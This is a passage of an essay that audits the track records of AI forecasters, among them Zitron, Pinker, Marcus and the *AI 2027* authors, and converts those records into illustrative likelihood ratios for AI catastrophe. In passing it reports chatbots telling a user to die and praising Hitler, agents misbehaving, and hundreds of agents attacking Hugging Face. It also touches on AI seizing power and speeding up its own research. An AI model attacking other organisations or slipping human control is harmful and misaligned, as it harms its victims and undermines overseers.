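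If anything, *AI 2027* was too reassuring about AI behaviour. It forecast that by late 2025 there would be no more real-world incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as when Google's Gemini told a user to die. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in the "MechaHitler" episode. The team lists this only as a possible counterexample, because users had prompted some of it and the forecast excluded behaviour that users prompted deliberately.

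### Zitron, Pinker and Marcus

Luu picked Zitron for being widely cited, a rule that doesn't depend on how his forecasts turned out. Luu also disclosed possible biases. Luu owns shares in AI companies through index funds, has some early-stage investments with relatively little AI in them, doesn't work at an AI lab, and once failed an interview at one. In 2015, Luu wrote that people underestimated how many jobs AI could replace, so Luu did not start out neutral on everything.

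Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* sums up the result as "one wrong prediction after another". In the talk where Zitron called Meta a dying company, he also said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Revenue at Google's parent company rose 15% in 2025 and 23% in the first half of 2026, and Microsoft's rose 17% and 18% over the same periods. "Dying" has no deadline, so a defender could say that the companies haven't died yet. Luu rightly rejects that reading as against the spirit of what Zitron said, because Zitron had claimed that the companies were already desperate.

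The audit covers only Zitron, whose forecasts are mostly about whether technology companies will make money. Luu notes that people cite him so they can say somebody has looked at the numbers. Anyone who expected the AI business to collapse because Zitron said so should no longer rely on that reason. The audit doesn't affect sceptics who reached their views without him, and whether AI companies succeed or fail doesn't show whether their products are dangerous.

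Pinker's forecasts are about capability, and Alexander picks out three in his reply to Pinker's open letter. In 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker doubted that language models would get much more intelligent. In a 2022 debate, he guessed that larger models would still fail at simple sums like "two trophies plus one", while Alexander predicted that GPT-4 and GPT-5 would manage them. In 2023, when the models couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, Pinker wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

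The first two forecasts are clear misses. Whether the third is a miss depends on what "it" refers to. On METR's tests, the length of tasks AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026, about twelve doublings. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by a fairly steady 15 points a year, but as Naam points out, it was designed so that steady gains reflect exponential growth. So on the most natural reading, Pinker was wrong there too. All three forecasts rest on the belief that the models were near their limits. With a correlation of 0.8 between them, they amount to about 1.2 independent misses.

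Alexander is Pinker's opponent and chose the quotations, which would normally be a reason for caution, but Pinker himself has admitted underestimating the models. The 2022 exchange is also unusually good evidence, because a warner and a sceptic answered the same question before the outcome was known and the warner's answer proved more accurate.

In his letter Pinker argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that people can extrapolate from animals to humans to a superintelligence that knows everything. Any intelligent system, he says, is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and cites research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. This is a good answer to that argument. Pinker also argues that intelligent systems can learn about the world only by observation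 and experiment, so even a very clever machine would have to run experiments at the speed of the real world. His failed forecasts have no bearing on this second argument, which readers have to judge on its merits. His refusal to debate Alexander in public, which some warners hold against him, doesn't belong in his record because it isn't a forecast.

Marcus has a better record than either. He forecast that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage by the end of 2025. That forecast, listed in *2025 in AI predictions*, appears to have held, since nobody is publicly known to have shown a system doing five. But it was fairly easy to get right, because several of the tasks call for prize-winning work. The same collection rates Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false, and Marcus deserves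 some credit for resisting such claims when many people believed them.

Marcus's larger forecast, that the main weaknesses of language models would not all be gone by the summer of 2028, is still open. It is much safer than it sounds, because a single remaining weakness would make it correct. A fairer test would count how many of the weaknesses he listed remain. Some of the supporting remarks in his essay have aged badly. In 2025 he was hard-pressed to find any area in which language models acted without human help, but a year later Hugging Face knew of one. He also saw no evidence that they could compete with human scientists outside menial work such as completing code, but AI has since helped to settle an 87-year-old problem in mathematics.

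He called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro. That was too harsh for the parts that have come due, where events have moved at 65% to 75% of the predicted speed, but nobody can mark the part where humanity dies.

Marcus and Zitron are both progress sceptics, so we can't learn much about danger scepticism from their records. Danger sceptics like Kaplan have hardly any resolved forecasts. Their main claim, that very capable AI will not be catastrophic, is as untested as the claim that it will be.

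### One table for both sides

The last column gives the likelihood ratio by which each row should multiply a reader's odds that AI will cause a catastrophe. The ratios are illustrative judgements, and another careful marker would choose somewhat different ones.

| Kind of forecast | Warners | Sceptics | Illustrative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2021 scenario mostly right. *AI 2027* right on direction, at 65–75% of its pace, with dates that kept moving | Pinker wrong three times for one reason. Marcus right once, with his main forecast open until 2028 | 1.05 to 1.5 |
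| Behaviour of AI systems | Undated warnings about agents came true in 2026. *AI 2027* too optimistic about 2025 | Few forecasts. Kaplan blames a badly built test | 1 to 1.3 |
| Economic effects | Good on AI companies' revenue. No transformation of the wider economy yet | Zitron wrong about the companies. Hanania's question about growth and jobs still stands | 0.7 to 1 |
| Catastrophe | Nothing resolved | Nothing resolved | 1 |

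The capability row needs an extra step, because a good record on progress is evidence about when very capable AI will arrive and only indirectly about catastrophe. Suppose that forecasters of fast progress would have a record this good 60% of the time if AI that can take over AI research is less than ten years away, and 30% of the time if it isn't. The ratio in favour of early arrival is then k = 2. If a catastrophe can happen only after such AI arrives, the ratio in favour of a catastrophe is

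k / (ka + 1 − a),

where a is the chance the reader gives to early arrival without a catastrophe following. A danger sceptic with a = 90% gets 1.05, and a progress sceptic with a = 30% gets 1.5. The experts' advantage of 3 or 4 to 1 over superforecasters on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament would suggest a higher k. But anyone can now see past progress without consulting a forecaster, and Naam's data suggest that tests exaggerate it, so 2 is high enough. Yudkowsky's early misses, which *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* collects, and his win on the Olympiad question roughly cancel out.

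For the behaviour row, suppose that someone who expects a catastrophe would have given a public incident like the Hugging Face attack a 90% chance by now. If ordinary careless engineering had a 70% chance of producing one, the ratio is about 1.3. If that chance was also 90%, the ratio is 1. The old warnings get credit for foresight either way, but the incident changes the odds of a catastrophe only if it would have been less likely on the way to a safe future.

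The ratio in the economic row depends on why the economy has changed so little. A reader who thinks that whatever slows AI down in ordinary firms would also stop it from seizing power might expect an economy this calm 90% of the time if no catastrophe is coming and 65% of the time if one is, which gives a ratio of 0.7. A reader who expects AI companies to automate their own research first, while other firms carry on as usual, gets a ratio of 1. Hanania is right that forecasters of fast progress have not yet earned any credit for predicting a changed world, and their good revenue forecasts don't earn them that credit.

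The catastrophe row will stay blank for both warners and sceptics until at least November 2027, when the 20% forecast by Shlegeris that Wennerberg quotes reaches its deadline.

Multiplying the low ends gives about 0.7, and multiplying the high ends gives about 2.

| Combined ratio | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a sceptical critic) | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |
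| 0.7 (low end of the table) | 0.7% | 7% | 41% |
| 2 (high end of the table) | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| 4 (a worried critic) | 4% | 31% | 80% |

A reader who expected both fast progress and some misbehaving agents, and who finds the calm economy reassuring, gets 0.7. A reader who doubted that AI would get this far, was surprised by the attack on Hugging Face, and gave the economy no weight gets 2. That 2 is slightly too high because the rows overlap. Agents have to be very capable to break into another company, so someone surprised by both their skill and their disobedience risks counting the skill twice.

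The capability and economic rows affect the result most. Without the economic row, the range would be 1.05 to 2, and nobody would become less worried. Without the capability row, it would be 0.7 to 1.3. Deleting Zitron's and Pinker's much-discussed failures would barely change the table, because anyone can see the progress they doubted.

A fair critic on the sceptics' side would start with Naam's data. If AI can reliably do only a few minutes of real work in the companies that build it, the fast forecasters' record covers only performance on tests, and k might be 0.75 instead of 2. For a reader with a = 30%, the capability ratio falls to 0.8. The critic would add that people had long expected agents to misbehave, so the only new evidence was that humans contained them, which might add a factor of 0.9. Multiplying these by 0.7 for the economy gives about 0.5.

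A fair critic on the warners' side would start with METR's report. If AI is already speeding up its own development by a factor of 1.7, the people who expected this in 2027 named a date a few months too late, and k might be 4, which gives 2.1 for the same reader. The critic would also doubt that careless engineering alone would have led hundreds of agents to attack another company. They might put the chance of that at 50%, which gives 1.8 for behaviour. They would give no weight to the slow economy, because AI companies use their best models themselves before they sell them, so the product of the two factors is about 4.

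The two critics differ by a factor of eight, and they disagree most about whether AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic could help settle that by publishing the evidence it blacked out, and OpenAI and Google could help by continuing to release figures on how well their agents do real work.
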